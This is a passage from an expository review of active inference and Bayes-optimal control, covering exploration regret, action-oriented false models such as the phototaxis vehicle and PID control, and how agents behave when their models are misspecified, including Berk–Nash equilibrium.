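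They tested the terms in three grid worlds whose layout the agent didn't know, running each method for 1,000 episodes. In Frozen Lake, the agent has to avoid holes and can switch on a scanner that stays on. Full active inference succeeded in 95.9 per cent of episodes, compared with 54.5 per cent for a planner that only maximised expected reward. In RockSample, the agent can check a distant rock before deciding whether to collect it. Full active inference earned an average reward of 4.01 and retrieved 98.7 per cent of the good rocks. Agents using the other methods went straight to the exit for a reward of 1.00. In Wumpus World, the agent has to infer where hazards are from local clues. Full active inference succeeded in 40.7 per cent of episodes, compared with 24.0 per cent for the next-best method.

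The other methods were the same planner with some terms removed, so the experiment doesn't compare active inference with reinforcement learning. All of them held their beliefs about the layout fixed while planning, so the reward-maximising version couldn't predict that checking a rock would change its beliefs. A Bayes-optimal planner would predict this and could choose to check without a bonus for doing so. The agents also had an easier modelling problem than most robots do, because the true layout was always among those they considered (8 in RockSample and 25 in Wumpus World).

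### Why information gain fades too fast

The results of Wei and of Da Costa and colleagues assume that the agent already knows the transition probabilities. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (Kandemir and Çelikok, preprint, October 2026) studies agents that have to learn them. It compares active inference with Bayes-UCBVI, a reinforcement-learning algorithm with strong regret guarantees. The two agents hold the same beliefs about the transition probabilities, and in the main comparison they differ only in what they add to an action's estimated value to encourage exploration.

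Bayes-UCBVI adds an allowance for the possibility that the agent has had bad luck so far. Such an allowance is valid if, with high probability, it is at least as large as the amount by which the agent underestimates the action's value. Errors in an average shrink as 1/√N, where N is the number of times the agent has tried the action, so the allowance mustn't shrink faster than that. The information an agent expects to gain about the transition probabilities shrinks as 1/N, which is too fast. Ignoring constants, at N = 100 the information gain is 0.01, while a valid allowance would be 0.1. At N = 10,000 the figures are 0.0001 and 0.01.

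For example, suppose the true probability that the wheels grip on tile 6 is 0.55. Going right is the better way to reach either end of the corridor whenever this probability is above roughly 0.47, so the robot should go right. But by bad luck, the wheels have gripped on only 45 of its 100 attempts. Suppose for simplicity that the robot adds the allowance directly to its estimate of the probability. An allowance of 0.1 raises the estimate from 0.45 to 0.55, so the robot tries again and eventually corrects its mistake. An allowance of 0.01 raises it only to 0.46, so the robot goes left, and it keeps going left because it gets no more data about tile 6.

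Kandemir and Çelikok call this "lock-out" and prove that it can happen in an environment with only four states, two actions and two steps per episode. An agent that always takes the highest-scoring action and uses raw information gain to explore has at least a 1-in-24 chance of trying the best action only a limited number of times, however long it runs, so its expected regret grows in proportion to the number of episodes. Multiplying the information gain by a larger constant delays the problem but doesn't remove it.

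An agent that samples its actions from probabilities doesn't lock itself out in this way, but if its sampling rule stays the same, it keeps choosing bad actions at some minimum rate even after it has learned which ones are bad. Kandemir and Çelikok show that this also makes regret grow in proportion to the number of episodes, for both active inference and control as inference.

The proposed fix is to take the square root of the information gain, which turns 0.01 into 0.1 in the example. The agent multiplies this by the range of possible future values and a factor for the desired level of confidence, then adds a smaller correction. The square root comes from Pinsker's inequality, which limits the difference between a quantity's averages under two distributions in proportion to the square root of the divergence between them. If the agent also distinguishes all the states it needs to, its regret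 now grows roughly as the square root of the number of episodes, so quadrupling the episodes roughly doubles the regret.

With a fixed reward, the repaired agent's guarantee is no better than Bayes-UCBVI's, and its bound is larger by a factor that depends on how many next states an action can lead to. It has an advantage when someone chooses new goals after seeing the agent's data. For example, an experimenter might read a robot's logs and send it wherever its estimates are most misleading. Bayes-UCBVI's allowances are reliable for a goal fixed beforehand, but a goal chosen this way can lock the agent out. If the repaired agent starts with a uniform prior, its allowance covers every goal at once. Kandemir and Çelikok note that another family of reinforcement-learning methods already has this property, so it isn't unique to active inference. They also disclose that AI agents found the counter-examples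 behind their lower bounds, which is a good reason for others to check the proofs.

### How active inference performs against reinforcement learning

Akgül and colleagues write that active inference has so far brought no major practical gains to state-of-the-art reinforcement learning. In their view, much of the work that combines active inference with modern machine learning has rediscovered familiar ways to explore, such as rewarding information gain. Da Costa and colleagues summarised earlier experiments more favourably, reporting that active inference often matched and sometimes beat reinforcement learning, with marked improvements in changing environments. But they considered it an open question whether active inference could handle the harder problems that reinforcement learning solves.

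One obstacle is the number of plans an agent must compare. With four actions, there are more than a million ten-step sequences. Da Costa and colleagues describe ways to reduce the work, including searching only some of the sequences and training a neural network to plan. These shortcuts make the agent depend on the quality of the search or the network as well as on its model. Model-based reinforcement learning has the same difficulty.

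Distributional active inference, an algorithm by Akgül and colleagues, avoids the problem by not learning a transition model. It builds on *distributional reinforcement learning*, which predicts the whole range of possible future rewards, while ordinary methods predict only the average. To this it adds a learned, probabilistic summary of states and actions, which the researchers derive from active inference. Akgül and colleagues tested the algorithm on 19 continuous-control tasks, including soft robots that walk or handle objects and simulated bodies controlled from camera images.

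Four methods were each run ten times on the seven soft-robot tasks and ranked by the area under the learning curve, which favors fast learning. A rank of 1 is best.

| Method | Average rank |
|---|---|
| Distributional active inference | 1.5 |
| The same method without the active-inference part | 2.0 |
| DSAC, a leading distributional method | 2.9 |
| DRND, a model-free method built for exploration | 3.2 |

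The second row is the most informative comparison because it isolates what the active-inference part adds. The two methods in that row differ by half a rank, which is less than the standard deviation of either method's rank (0.7 and 0.8), and ranks don't show how much faster the robots learned.

A smaller experiment suggests that the benefit comes from learning a compact summary of the state. The agent moved around a two-dimensional grid in which only one hidden dimension mattered for reward. As the distance to the goal grew, distributional active inference kept reaching it, while a model-based method and an ordinary distributional method failed. When the grid had no simpler hidden structure, distributional active inference did about as well as the ordinary distributional method. The algorithm has no explicit reward for information, so these results give less support to expected free energy.

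### Does active inference depend less on an accurate model?

Active inference depends on its model at least as much as other planning methods do. Wei derives a general upper bound on the regret of a planner that is optimal for one decision problem but acts in another. The part of the bound due to errors in the transition probabilities grows with the square of the planning horizon. It is also proportional to the largest absolute reward the planner uses, so adding an information reward can increase it.

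The agent can also merge states that it should tell apart. A robot, for example, might treat two kinds of floor as the same because they look alike. Kandemir and Çelikok show that this adds a loss of reward in every episode, and that the same upper bound on the loss applies to the repaired active-inference agent and to Bayes-UCBVI. If the merged states have the same rewards, the bound is proportional to ½H²η, where H is the number of steps and η is the greatest difference between the merged states' transition probabilities, summed over the possible outcomes. If one floor always grips and the other grips 99 per cent of the time, η is 0.02. Over ten steps the formula gives 1, compared with a maximum possible reward of 10. More exploration doesn't remove this loss, because the agent still can't represent the difference between the merged states.

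An active-inference agent that learns which states to merge can also come to prefer a worse action because that action produces many different observations. Kandemir and Çelikok describe an environment where this happens. The agent chooses groupings by how well they predict observations, and it also seeks information about what each group of states looks like. An agent that chose its groupings by how well they predict future reward would avoid this problem.

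Even a perfect model doesn't always help. In one common version of expected free energy, an agent that can see its state gets an information reward equal to the uncertainty of the next state. This reward is 0.56 nats per attempt on the slippery tile and zero on a dry one. Even if the robot knows the exact odds on tile 6, it still earns the reward on every attempt there. Kandemir and Çelikok prove that an agent with this reward can have regret that grows in proportion to the number of episodes, even if it starts with the true transition probabilities and rewards.

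## Can an active-inference agent act well on a false model?

An active-inference agent can act well on a false model, as several simulations by researchers at the University of Sussex show. Their agents use *action-oriented models*, which capture only what matters for the agent's behaviour and may misdescribe the rest. Even a model with the true transition probabilities doesn't guarantee good actions.

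### A vehicle that drives towards light

Baltieri and Buckley (2017), in *An active inference implementation of phototaxis*, simulated a round vehicle that steers towards a lamp. It has a wheel with its own motor on each side, two light sensors at the front, and a sensor on each wheel that measures its speed. They could have given the vehicle a model containing its own position and the lamp's. Instead they gave it a model with only four hidden quantities: the light on the left, the light on the right and the speeds of the two wheels. In the model, each sensor reads its own quantity plus some noise, and two equations connect the light to the wheels:

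left wheel speed = light on the right + noise

right wheel speed = light on the left + noise

Nothing outside the vehicle works like this, because light falling on a sensor doesn't turn a wheel. In the simulation, each motor sets its wheel's speed, and the light readings depend on where the vehicle is and which way it faces. The model doesn't predict how the light will change as the vehicle moves.

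The vehicle reaches the lamp because its motors make the false equations true. Suppose the left sensor reads 0.8 and the right 0.5. The model predicts a speed of 0.8 for the right wheel and 0.5 for the left. The motors cancel any difference between predicted and measured speeds, so the right wheel turns faster and the vehicle swings left, towards the lamp. When it faces the lamp, the two readings are equal and it drives straight ahead, speeding up as the light gets stronger. This worked from random starting positions, and also when Baltieri and Buckley randomly varied the model's precisions.

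Free energy reached its minimum in less than a tenth of a second, but the vehicle took about two seconds to reach the lamp. Low free energy meant only that the wheel speeds matched the light readings, because the model contains no goal of reaching the lamp.

The model is accurate in one respect, since each motor command does change the speed of its own wheel in the expected direction. Finding the lamp also depends on which false equations the model uses. If they instead make each wheel's speed depend on the light on its own side, the vehicle turns and drives away from the lamp. These equations are no more false as physics than the original ones, so we can't predict which vehicle will find the lamp from how false its model is.

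Assigning precision wrongly can also stop the vehicle from moving. It needs high precision on the light readings, less on the two equations and least on the wheel sensors. When Baltieri and Buckley instead put high precision on the wheel sensors and low precision on the equations, the vehicle's estimate of each wheel's speed followed the sensor. For a stationary wheel, both were zero, so the motor had no error to cancel and the vehicle stayed still. They compare this to akinesia, an inability to start moving that occurs in some disorders of motor control. The vehicle correctly estimated both the light and its own lack of movement, but failed to move because it gave too little weight to a false equation.

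The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg had already described a vehicle that does the same thing with crossed connections between its sensors and motors. Baltieri and Buckley admit that their version is "rather complicated", and that one could deny it has a generative model because it can't accurately predict its sensory data. The simulation shows that a simple reflex can be written as a generative model, and that driving to a lamp across an open floor doesn't require a model of how the light changes with movement.

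### Feedback control and the imaginary spring

Engineers have long controlled machines without detailed models by using *PID control*. The letters stand for proportional, integral and derivative, the three terms that the controller adds up to get its command u:

u = K₁e + K₂∫e dt + K₃ de/dt

Here e is the error, the target minus the sensor reading. The proportional term responds to the present error, the integral term to the sum of all past errors, and the derivative term to how fast the error is changing. The engineer chooses the three constants.

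The integral term corrects for unmodelled disturbances. Suppose a car on cruise control at 100 km/h reaches a hill that requires 10 extra units of thrust. With only a proportional term that adds 2 units for every km/h of error, the car settles at 95 km/h, where the error of 5 km/h produces the extra 10 units. An integral term keeps growing as long as any error remains. It stops growing when the car is back at 100 km/h and the integral term supplies all 10 units.

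At that point the controller stores a number that matches the pull of the hill, but it has no representation of a hill. A steady headwind of the same strength would have produced the same number, so the controller can't predict when the car will reach the top. When the road levels out, the controller still supplies the extra thrust, and the car goes too fast until errors in the opposite direction cancel the stored sum.

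Baltieri and Buckley (2019), in *PID Control as a Process of Active Inference with Linear Generative Models*, derived this method from active inference. Recall that an active-inference controller changes its command in whatever direction reduces its precision-weighted prediction errors. Suppose it tracks the car's speed, the rate at which the speed changes and the rate at which that rate changes. Suppose also that its model insists so firmly on the target that it always predicts 100 km/h, and that it treats a stronger command as raising all three readings. The command then changes at the rate

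du/dt = π₀e + π₁ de/dt + π₂ d²e/dt²

where the πs are the precisions of the three readings. Adding up these changes over time gives

u = π₀∫e dt + π₁e + π₂ de/dt

This is PID control, with precisions in place of the engineer's constants. Millidge, Seth and Buckley suggest in *Predictive Coding* (2021) that the equivalence makes PID's hidden assumptions explicit, so engineers can add what they know about a system in a principled way. Lanillos and colleagues describe an active-inference controller that becomes a PI controller (PID without the derivative term) as one of its parameters grows without limit.

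A further simulation, which Baltieri and Buckley (2019) describe in *Nonmodular architectures of cognitive systems based on active inference*, compares a false model with a nearly true one. A 1 kg block slides on a frictionless surface, and an agent has to bring it to rest at position zero by pushing it. The block's real acceleration equals the agent's push plus any outside force, apart from noise. One agent uses the standard combination of a Kalman filter and an optimal controller, and its model gives the acceleration as the push alone. This is correct as long as there is no outside force. The active-inference agent's model leaves out the push and contains a spring and a damper that don't exist:

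acceleration = −α₁ × position − α₂ × velocity

In the agent's model, an imaginary spring and damper pull the block towards zero and slow it down. The model predicts the desired motion, and the agent pushes until its sensor readings match that prediction.

With no outside force, the standard agent estimated the block's motion well and stopped it at the target from five random starts. When Baltieri and Buckley added a force that the agent's model didn't include, its estimates became inaccurate and the block drifted away. The active-inference agent also estimated the motion badly, but it still brought the block to the target. It used integral control, meaning that its push kept growing as long as the sensor readings differed from its predictions.

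The standard agent's model had only one mistake, while the successful agent's model was wrong about the physics throughout. But integral control, not the false spring, cancelled the outside force. An engineer could give the standard agent an integral term, or extend its filter to estimate unknown forces. The experiment is therefore better evidence for using integral control than for using false models.

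### Learning a model while pursuing a goal

In these simulations the designers wrote the models. *Learning action-oriented models through active inference* (Tschantz, Seth and Buckley, 2020) studied agents that learn part of their models from experience. The agents are simplified bacteria looking for the source of a chemical. At each step, a bacterium senses whether it is facing up or down the chemical gradient. It can then *run*, moving one unit forward, or *tumble*, turning in a random new direction. A good strategy is to run when facing up the gradient and tumble when facing down.

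The model has two states, facing up and facing down the gradient, and no map. The bacterium starts with random beliefs about how likely each state is after running or tumbling from either one, and has to learn these probabilities. All the bacteria prefer to observe that they are facing up the gradient, but they follow four strategies while learning. Goal-seekers choose the action they expect to bring the preferred observation. Information-seekers choose the action they expect to teach them most about the transition probabilities. Balanced agents score actions on both criteria and add the scores, as in expected free energy. A final group acts at random.

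Tschantz and colleagues then stopped the learning and tested the models. They placed each bacterium 400 units from the source and let it act for 1,000 steps. Every bacterium now chose its actions with the balanced strategy, so that only the learned models differed. They averaged the results over 300 models for each training strategy and length.

The balanced agents needed the least training and consistently finished close to the source. Information-seekers and random agents also learned usable models, but more slowly. Goal-seekers hardly improved on untrained bacteria, however long they trained. The table compares how accurate the models were and how many bacteria still failed after 4,000 steps of learning. A bacterium failed if it got no more than 50 units closer to the source.

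| How the bacterium learned | Accuracy over all transitions | Accuracy for the actions it chose | Failed after 4,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-seeking | Lowest | Highest | 36% |
| Balanced | Third | Second | 0% |
| Random actions | Joint highest | Third | 0% |
| Information-seeking | Joint highest | Lowest | 0% |

The balanced agents performed best, although their models were less accurate overall than the information-seekers' models. They had spent most of their training running up the gradient, so they learned more than any other group about the effects of running when facing up. They learned much less about the other three combinations of state and action. When Tschantz and colleagues reversed the preference, the balanced agents and goal-seekers learned more about running down the gradient instead.

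The goal-seekers show that an agent can accurately predict the effects of the actions it takes and still act badly. Suppose a bacterium starts out believing that if it runs while facing up, it has a 0.3 probability of still facing up afterwards. The true probability is close to 1. Tumbling leaves it facing up about half the time, so tumbling looks better and it never runs. It soon predicts the effects of tumbling very well, but it never discovers its mistake about running. Tschantz and colleagues found this mistake in a randomly chosen failed model. They call the process a *bad bootstrap*, in which the agent's poor model leads it to collect data that can't correct the model. Giving the agents 10,000 steps to learn didn't change the results.

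An agent that balances its goal against information gain can recover from a failed model. When Tschantz and colleagues gave one such agent, a simulated bacterium, a failed model, it tumbled for about 900 steps. As it learned, it expected less information from tumbling but the same amount from running. Running eventually had the higher total score, so the bacterium ran, discovered that this kept it facing up the gradient and continued. Recovery isn't guaranteed in every environment, since Kandemir and Çelikok proved that information gain can fade too fast to correct a mistake. Tschantz and colleagues also multiplied the goal score by 1/10 to keep it in a similar range to the information score, so the balance depended partly on a number they chose.

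They conclude that their agents did well not only despite their models' inaccuracies but also because of them. The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. They count the preference for facing up the gradient as a false belief, but it works as a goal, and the bacteria don't use it to predict what running will do. They also point to the balanced agents, which learned quickly because they didn't spend time on facts they had little use for. The agents' errors about those facts were a side effect, and nothing in the experiment suggests that correcting them without using more data would have made the agents worse at finding the source.

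### Not knowing one's own actions

The agent with the sliding block had no record of its own pushes. This did little harm because integral control responds to the total error, whatever caused it. Lacking a record could matter more for an agent that plans, since it needs to work out where its past actions have taken it. *Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025) compares planners that know which actions they have taken with planners that must infer them. One reason to study agents that must infer their actions is that, according to one theory of motor control, humans and other animals have no internal copy of their motor commands.

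An action-unaware agent keeps a separate set of beliefs for every plan it might have been following. It checks how well each plan explains its observations and combines this with the plan's expected free energy to decide what to do next. An agent that knows its actions needs only one set of beliefs about the past.

The experiments used ten agents of each kind in a T-shaped maze and a 3 × 3 grid. The agents could see which tile they were on but had to learn where each action would take them.

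| | Knows its past actions | Has to infer them |
|---|---|---|
| Maze: all ten agents succeed from episode | 33 | 36 |
| Grid: all ten agents first succeed in episode | 37 | 38 |
| Grid: sets of beliefs about the past at each step | 1 | 256 |

The two kinds of agent learned nearly identical transition probabilities, but some agents of both kinds still failed in a few later maze episodes. In the grid, the success rate fell below 50 per cent in some episodes, and the largest drops were among the agents that had to infer their actions.

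The main drawback was the amount of computation. With n past states and m plans, the computation needed to infer the past grows in proportion to n for an agent that knows its actions and to nm for one that doesn't. In the grid, m is 256 because each plan has four steps and there are four possible actions at each step. Longer plans would quickly make the computation unmanageable.

These environments also made it easy for the agents to infer their actions. Each action had only one possible result from a given tile, and the agents could see their position, so an agent that had learned the grid could tell what it had done when it saw itself move one tile to the right. The corridor robot would have more trouble on slippery tile 6. If its wheels spin and it stays where it is, its position doesn't show whether it tried to go left or right, which would make it harder to learn how well the wheels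 grip in each direction.

### What the designers supplied

In each of these simulations, the researchers knew the environment and chose a model to suit it. Baltieri and Buckley needed to know how a two-wheeled vehicle steers in order to connect each light sensor to the opposite wheel, and they placed the resting point of the imaginary spring at the target. The vehicle and the block didn't have to learn any of this. Baltieri and Buckley suggest that evolution could take the designer's place in animals. That is plausible, but the simulations don't test how easily evolution or learning would find a useful false model among the useless ones.

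The bacteria come closest to such a test, since they learned their own transition probabilities. But Tschantz and colleagues chose the two states and acknowledge that they built this action-oriented representation into the model. A bacterium would have a harder problem if it had to discover from many chemical readings that the direction of the gradient matters. The task was also easy enough that some untrained bacteria with random models found their way towards the source.

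All the environments were small, too. The largest planning problem had nine tiles, and none of the agents had to interpret camera images or cope with other agents. The results show that a false model can be enough for some tasks, but we can't infer from them what proportion of real tasks are like that.

### Tools for control or accurate predictions?

In *Generative models as parsimonious descriptions of sensorimotor loops*, Baltieri and Buckley (2019) argue that generative models can and should describe the relationships between sensing and acting that matter for behaviour, and need not describe the world accurately. *A tale of two densities* similarly argues that an organism uses its generative model as a control system to choose actions that keep it alive.

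Poth, Tjøstheim and Stephens (2025), in *Rethinking intelligent behaviour through the lens of accurate prediction*, trace this kind of view through several researchers. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, a co-author of the bacteria study, wrote that perception results from "a more fundamental imperative towards homeostasis and control" and isn't designed to supply a detailed inner world model. The philosophers Jelle Bruineberg and Erik Rietveld treat free energy as a measure of how badly an agent, including its body, fits its surroundings. The agent can improve the fit by changing those surroundings, as an animal does when it wears a path to a feeding place. The philosopher Andy Clark also ties perception to the body's needs and abilities, but insists that it puts us in touch with the real causes of our sensations.

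Poth and colleagues agree that the body and its surroundings matter, but they make accurate prediction central to intelligent behaviour. They define accuracy as a combination of *trueness*, which is how close the average prediction is to the actual value, and *precision*, which is how narrowly the predictions are spread. An archer whose arrows land in a tight group to the left of the bullseye has precision without trueness. Poth and colleagues also want an agent to transfer accurate predictions from one context to another. Their example is the New Caledonian crow, which can bend a wire into a hook to get food when it has no ready-made tool.

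Much of the apparent disagreement comes from using "accurate" in different ways. Baltieri and Buckley deny that a model must correctly describe what causes an agent's sensations. Poth and colleagues require predictions to match actual values. The light-seeking vehicle's model is wrong about why its wheels turn, but its predictions of their speeds come true almost at once because its motors drive the wheels at those speeds. The balanced bacteria had poor models overall but learned a lot about running up the gradient, the prediction they relied on most.

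Some predictions, like the mouse's preference for cheese, are really goals, so it doesn't make sense to require them to be accurate. Another is the desired temperature in a temperature controller, which Poth and colleagues say can be interpreted as a prediction. Requiring accuracy makes more sense for forecasts. In another of their examples, a tick drops from a plant when it smells a passing mammal, and it is more likely to land on the animal if it accurately predicts where the smell is coming from.

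A real disagreement remains about how widely an agent's predictions should apply. If someone put a sheet of glass between the vehicle and the lamp, the vehicle would drive into the glass and keep pushing, because its model contains no obstacles. By Poth and colleagues' standard, this is a failure of intelligence, since the vehicle can't transfer what works on an open floor to a slightly different situation. A defender of action-oriented models could reply that the vehicle suits the environment it was built for, and that an animal that often met such barriers would need a richer model.

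Tschantz and colleagues expect that a fuller model might help when a new task requires unfamiliar patterns of movement. When the task reuses familiar patterns, as in going from walking to running, they think a narrow model could speed up learning because it leaves fewer possibilities to search. They left testing both predictions to future work.

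## What does Bayes-optimal control guarantee when the agent's assumptions are wrong?

The light-seeking vehicle acts well on a false model because its designers chose false assumptions that lead to good actions. A more general approach is to give an agent a prior over possible worlds and have it follow the Bayes-optimal policy. This policy makes the best possible use of the agent's evidence, but only relative to the prior and the models it covers. If those models don't include the true process, the agent's model is *misspecified*, and the agent can reason perfectly and still lose reward on every trial.

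### Planning with beliefs

A Bayes-optimal agent that can't see the state plans over its belief state, b. In slightly simplified notation, Wei gives the value of a belief as

V(b) = max over a of [R(b, a) + γ Σ P(o | b, a) V(b′)]

R(b, a) is the reward the agent expects from action a, and γ is the discount factor. The sum runs over every observation o that might follow, and b′ is the belief the agent would then hold. The formula therefore includes the value of what the agent will learn, which planning by expected free energy only approximates. But the agent calculates the expected rewards, probabilities and future beliefs from its own model, and the environment affects these calculations only once a real observation arrives.

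Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two options. It knows that option A succeeds 50 per cent of the time, but it doesn't know that option B succeeds 60 per cent of the time. The agent is pessimistic and assumes that B's success rate is either 30 or 45 per cent. B is worse than A at either rate, so trying B has no value as an experiment, because no result would change the agent's choice. The agent therefore always picks A and gets, on average, 0.1 fewer successes per trial than it would by picking B.

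An optimistic agent assumes that B's success rate is either 0.75 or 0.90. B is better than A at either rate, so the agent always picks B and loses no reward. Its belief settles on 0.75, and it keeps expecting more successes than it gets.

Each agent follows the Bayes-optimal policy for its own prior, and the closest value each prior allows is off by 0.15. Only the optimist acts well, because it still ranks A and B correctly despite its error.

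### The complete class theorem

The statistician Abraham Wald proved results that seem to give Bayes-optimality a firmer basis. One decision rule *dominates* another if its expected loss is no larger in any possible world and smaller in at least one. A rule is *admissible* if no other rule dominates it. Duanmu and Roy (2016), in *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk*, state the simplest form of Wald's *complete class theorem*, which is that if there are finitely many possible worlds and all losses are finite, every admissible rule is Bayes-optimal under some prior. Conversely, a rule is admissible if it is Bayes-optimal under a prior that gives every world positive probability.

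The essay *Complete Class* illustrates the theorem with two worlds. A safe action is worth 2 in both. A bet on the first world is worth 10 there and 1 in the second, and a bet on the second world reverses these payoffs. An agent that tosses a coin to choose between the bets can expect 5.5 in either world, so tossing the coin dominates the safe action, and no prior makes the safe action the best choice.

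To prove the theorem, we plot each rule as a point whose coordinates are its values in the different worlds. If a rule is admissible, none of the points that would improve on it are achievable. A flat surface then separates those points from the achievable ones, and its slope gives the probabilities of a prior under which the rule is optimal.

The theorem needs stronger conditions when there are infinitely many worlds. Duanmu and Roy note that it does not hold in general even when a world is described by only a few continuous quantities, but that compactness (roughly, a closed and bounded set of worlds) and strong regularity conditions can restore it. *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals* (2021) adds that a Bayes-optimal rule may be inadmissible. This can happen when the prior gives some world a probability of zero, because the agent then has no reason to avoid needless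 losses there.

Even when the conditions hold, the theorem shows only that the agent's behavior is Bayes-optimal under some prior. Suppose B's success rate is either 0.45 or 0.60 and the agent chooses once. The agent should choose A if it gives 0.60 a probability below 1/3 and B if that probability is above 1/3, so each choice is Bayes-optimal under some prior. An observer who sees a Bayes-optimal agent choose A learns that the agent thinks 0.60 is unlikely, but learns nothing about B's actual success rate. The observer in the corridor could infer something about the floor only because she knew that the robot chose well in the real corridor.

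Admissibility also rules out fewer policies as the agent considers more possible worlds. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) proves that every policy is admissible (the paper's term is "Pareto optimal") if the possible worlds include all computable environments. For any policy, some of those worlds reward exactly what it does, so no other policy can match it in every world.

### Flawless reasoning from a bad model

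In *Optimal inference with suboptimal models*, Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2015) apply the idea to psychiatry. They propose that people with an addiction may reason correctly from a poor generative model, and that researchers should look for the beliefs under which these people's choices are optimal. Active inference researchers already use "Bayes-optimal" to mean optimal relative to the agent's beliefs. Sajid and colleagues, for example, apply it to the outcomes most coherent with the agent's prior beliefs, and note that the resulting behaviour may not maximise reward.

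One example is a game in which a player holds a small offer of between 9 and 35 pence and can wait for one of 80 pence. On each turn, the large offer may arrive or the small one may disappear. Suppose the small offer is 20 pence, the large one has a probability of 0.1 of arriving next turn, and the small one has a probability of 0.4 of disappearing. Waiting one turn and then taking whatever is available is worth 0.1 × 80 + 0.5 × 20, or 18 pence, so the player should accept now. A player who thinks the probability of losing the offer is only 0.1 values waiting at 24 pence, and waits. This player's arithmetic is also correct, but because the assumed probability is wrong, they get 2 pence less on average than if they had accepted.

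Schwartenbeck and colleagues simulated 256 games for each of several sets of beliefs. Agents that overestimated the risk of losing the small offer accepted it early. So did agents with low "prior precision", meaning little initial confidence that their plans would succeed. The same impatience can therefore come from different beliefs. Schwartenbeck and colleagues suggest that it may result from excessive caution in obsessive-compulsive disorder and from low confidence in addiction. Agents that underestimated the risk waited too long, as a pathological gambler might.

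These simulations generate hypotheses about patients but don't test them. Finding a prior that fits someone's choices isn't enough to test them either, because such a prior will often exist whether or not the person reasons well. Schwartenbeck and colleagues go further than the theorem when they write that any behaviour a loss function can describe is Bayes-optimal under some prior. With the payoffs in the two-world example, no prior explains choosing the safe action. If researchers can choose the utility function as well, they can explain any behaviour, as the review *Bayesian inferences about the self (and others)* acknowledges. The review adds that some behaviour, such as behaviour caused by dementia, probably does come from broken inference.

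A fitted belief is more convincing if it predicts something besides the choices used to fit it. In an earlier brain-imaging experiment with the same game, changes in the fitted precision matched activity in dopamine-producing regions of the midbrain.

### Learning when every model is wrong

If an agent's prior excludes the true model, more data can't lead the agent to it. Bayes' rule multiplies each model's probability by how well the model predicted the data, so a probability that starts at zero stays at zero. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that, under certain conditions, the agent's beliefs end up confined to a particular set of models. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, describe these as the models in the prior's support with the smallest Kullback–Leibler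 divergence from the truth.

For the two-option problem, the divergences are:

| Assumed success rate of B | Agent that allows it | Divergence from the true rate (nats per trial of B) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | Pessimist | 0.192 |
| 0.45 | Pessimist | 0.045 |
| 0.75 | Optimist | 0.054 |
| 0.90 | Optimist | 0.311 |

The optimist quickly converges on 0.75. If it starts with equal odds on 0.75 and 0.90, and B succeeds in 12 of the first 20 trials, the odds become 171 to 1 in favour of 0.75. If someone forced the pessimist to try B many times, it would settle on 0.45 and go back to A as soon as it could. Measured by divergence, the pessimist's best model is slightly closer to the truth than the optimist's, but it leads to the worse choice.

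Berk also found that beliefs may never settle. Suppose an agent thinks that a fair coin lands heads either 40 or 60 per cent of the time. The two models are equally far from the truth. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 60 per cent by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. A lead of ten heads, which is not unusual after 100 tosses, gives odds of 58 to 1. A later run of tails can make the agent just as confident of 40 per cent. With a correct model, its beliefs would converge on the true value.

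### When an agent's actions sustain its false belief

An agent that acts also chooses which data it gets. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2014) extends Berk's analysis to this case. For a single agent, a *Berk–Nash equilibrium* is a strategy paired with a belief, where the strategy is optimal given the belief and the belief includes only the models that best fit the data the strategy produces. Esponda and Pouzo measure fit by weighting the divergence for each action by how often the agent takes it. The behaviour of agents that learn by Bayes' rule and maximise their immediate payoff need not settle down, but they prove that if it does, it settles on such an equilibrium.

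The pessimist is in equilibrium from the start. It never picks B, so B has zero weight and both of its models fit everything it sees. For the optimist, B has all the weight, so only the 0.75 model fits what it sees.

An agent can also keep a false belief even if it tries every action. In one of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, an instructor watches a student perform, gives praise or criticism, and watches the student perform again. The two performances are independent draws from the same bell curve, so the feedback has no effect. But the instructor assumes the second performance will equal the first plus some effect of her feedback.

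Suppose she begins by criticising below-average performances and praising the rest. On average, the students she criticises start 0.8 standard deviations below the mean and perform at the mean the next time. She concludes that criticism raises performance by 0.8 and, by the same reasoning, that praise lowers it by 0.8. She therefore starts criticising some good performances too. Now she praises only exceptional ones, which are followed by the largest drops, so praise looks even more harmful.

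Criticising good work damages her reputation, which stops her from criticising everyone. If the damage is about 1.8 times the amount by which the work is above average, she criticises about 84 per cent of performances, whereas the best policy is to criticise only the worse half. She has plenty of data on both praise and criticism, so more experiments of the same kind wouldn't help.

Some misspecified models do no harm in equilibrium. Esponda and Pouzo describe a worker who doesn't realise that her tax rate rises with her income. Suppose her income equals her effort plus random variation, her tax is a quarter of her income squared, and her cost of effort is half her effort squared. Her best effort is 0.67. If she thinks tax is a fixed proportion of income, she mistakes her average rate for the rate on her next pound and works too hard, at 0.80. If she instead fits a straight line that needn't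 pass through zero, its slope matches the expected rate on her next pound at the effort she chooses, so she chooses 0.67 even though she is wrong about the tax schedule as a whole.

### Remedies and their costs

The obvious remedy is a wider prior. *Model averaging, optimal inference, and habit formation* (FitzGerald, Dolan and Friston, 2014) proposes that the brain averages the predictions of several models, weighted by the evidence for each. An agent with a wider prior needs more computation and can predict worse at first, as the mouse that considered every possible stocking frequency did.

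Including the truth in the prior isn't enough either. Suppose the pessimist gives B's true rate of 0.60 a probability of 1 per cent and puts the rest on 0.45, with a discount factor of 0.95. Even if a single trial would reveal B's true rate, trying B would raise the agent's expected discounted reward only if it gave 0.60 a probability above about 2.4 per cent. The agent therefore never tries B, as before.

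An agent that initially considers every success rate equally likely does try B. But if its first two attempts fail, which happens with probability 0.16, the Bayes-optimal policy is never to try B again. Esponda and Pouzo point to earlier research showing that an agent can optimally end up with false beliefs when experimenting means giving up immediate reward.

Very broad priors bring further problems. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) studies AIXI, a theoretical agent whose prior covers every computable environment. For any computable policy, there is a "dogmatic prior" that makes AIXI follow it as long as the policy's expected future reward doesn't fall too close to zero. It can do this by giving a high probability to worlds where departing from the policy ends all reward. Esponda and Pouzo limit their analysis to models with finitely many parameters because, with infinitely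 many, Bayesian updating need not converge to the truth for most priors, even when the model class contains the truth.

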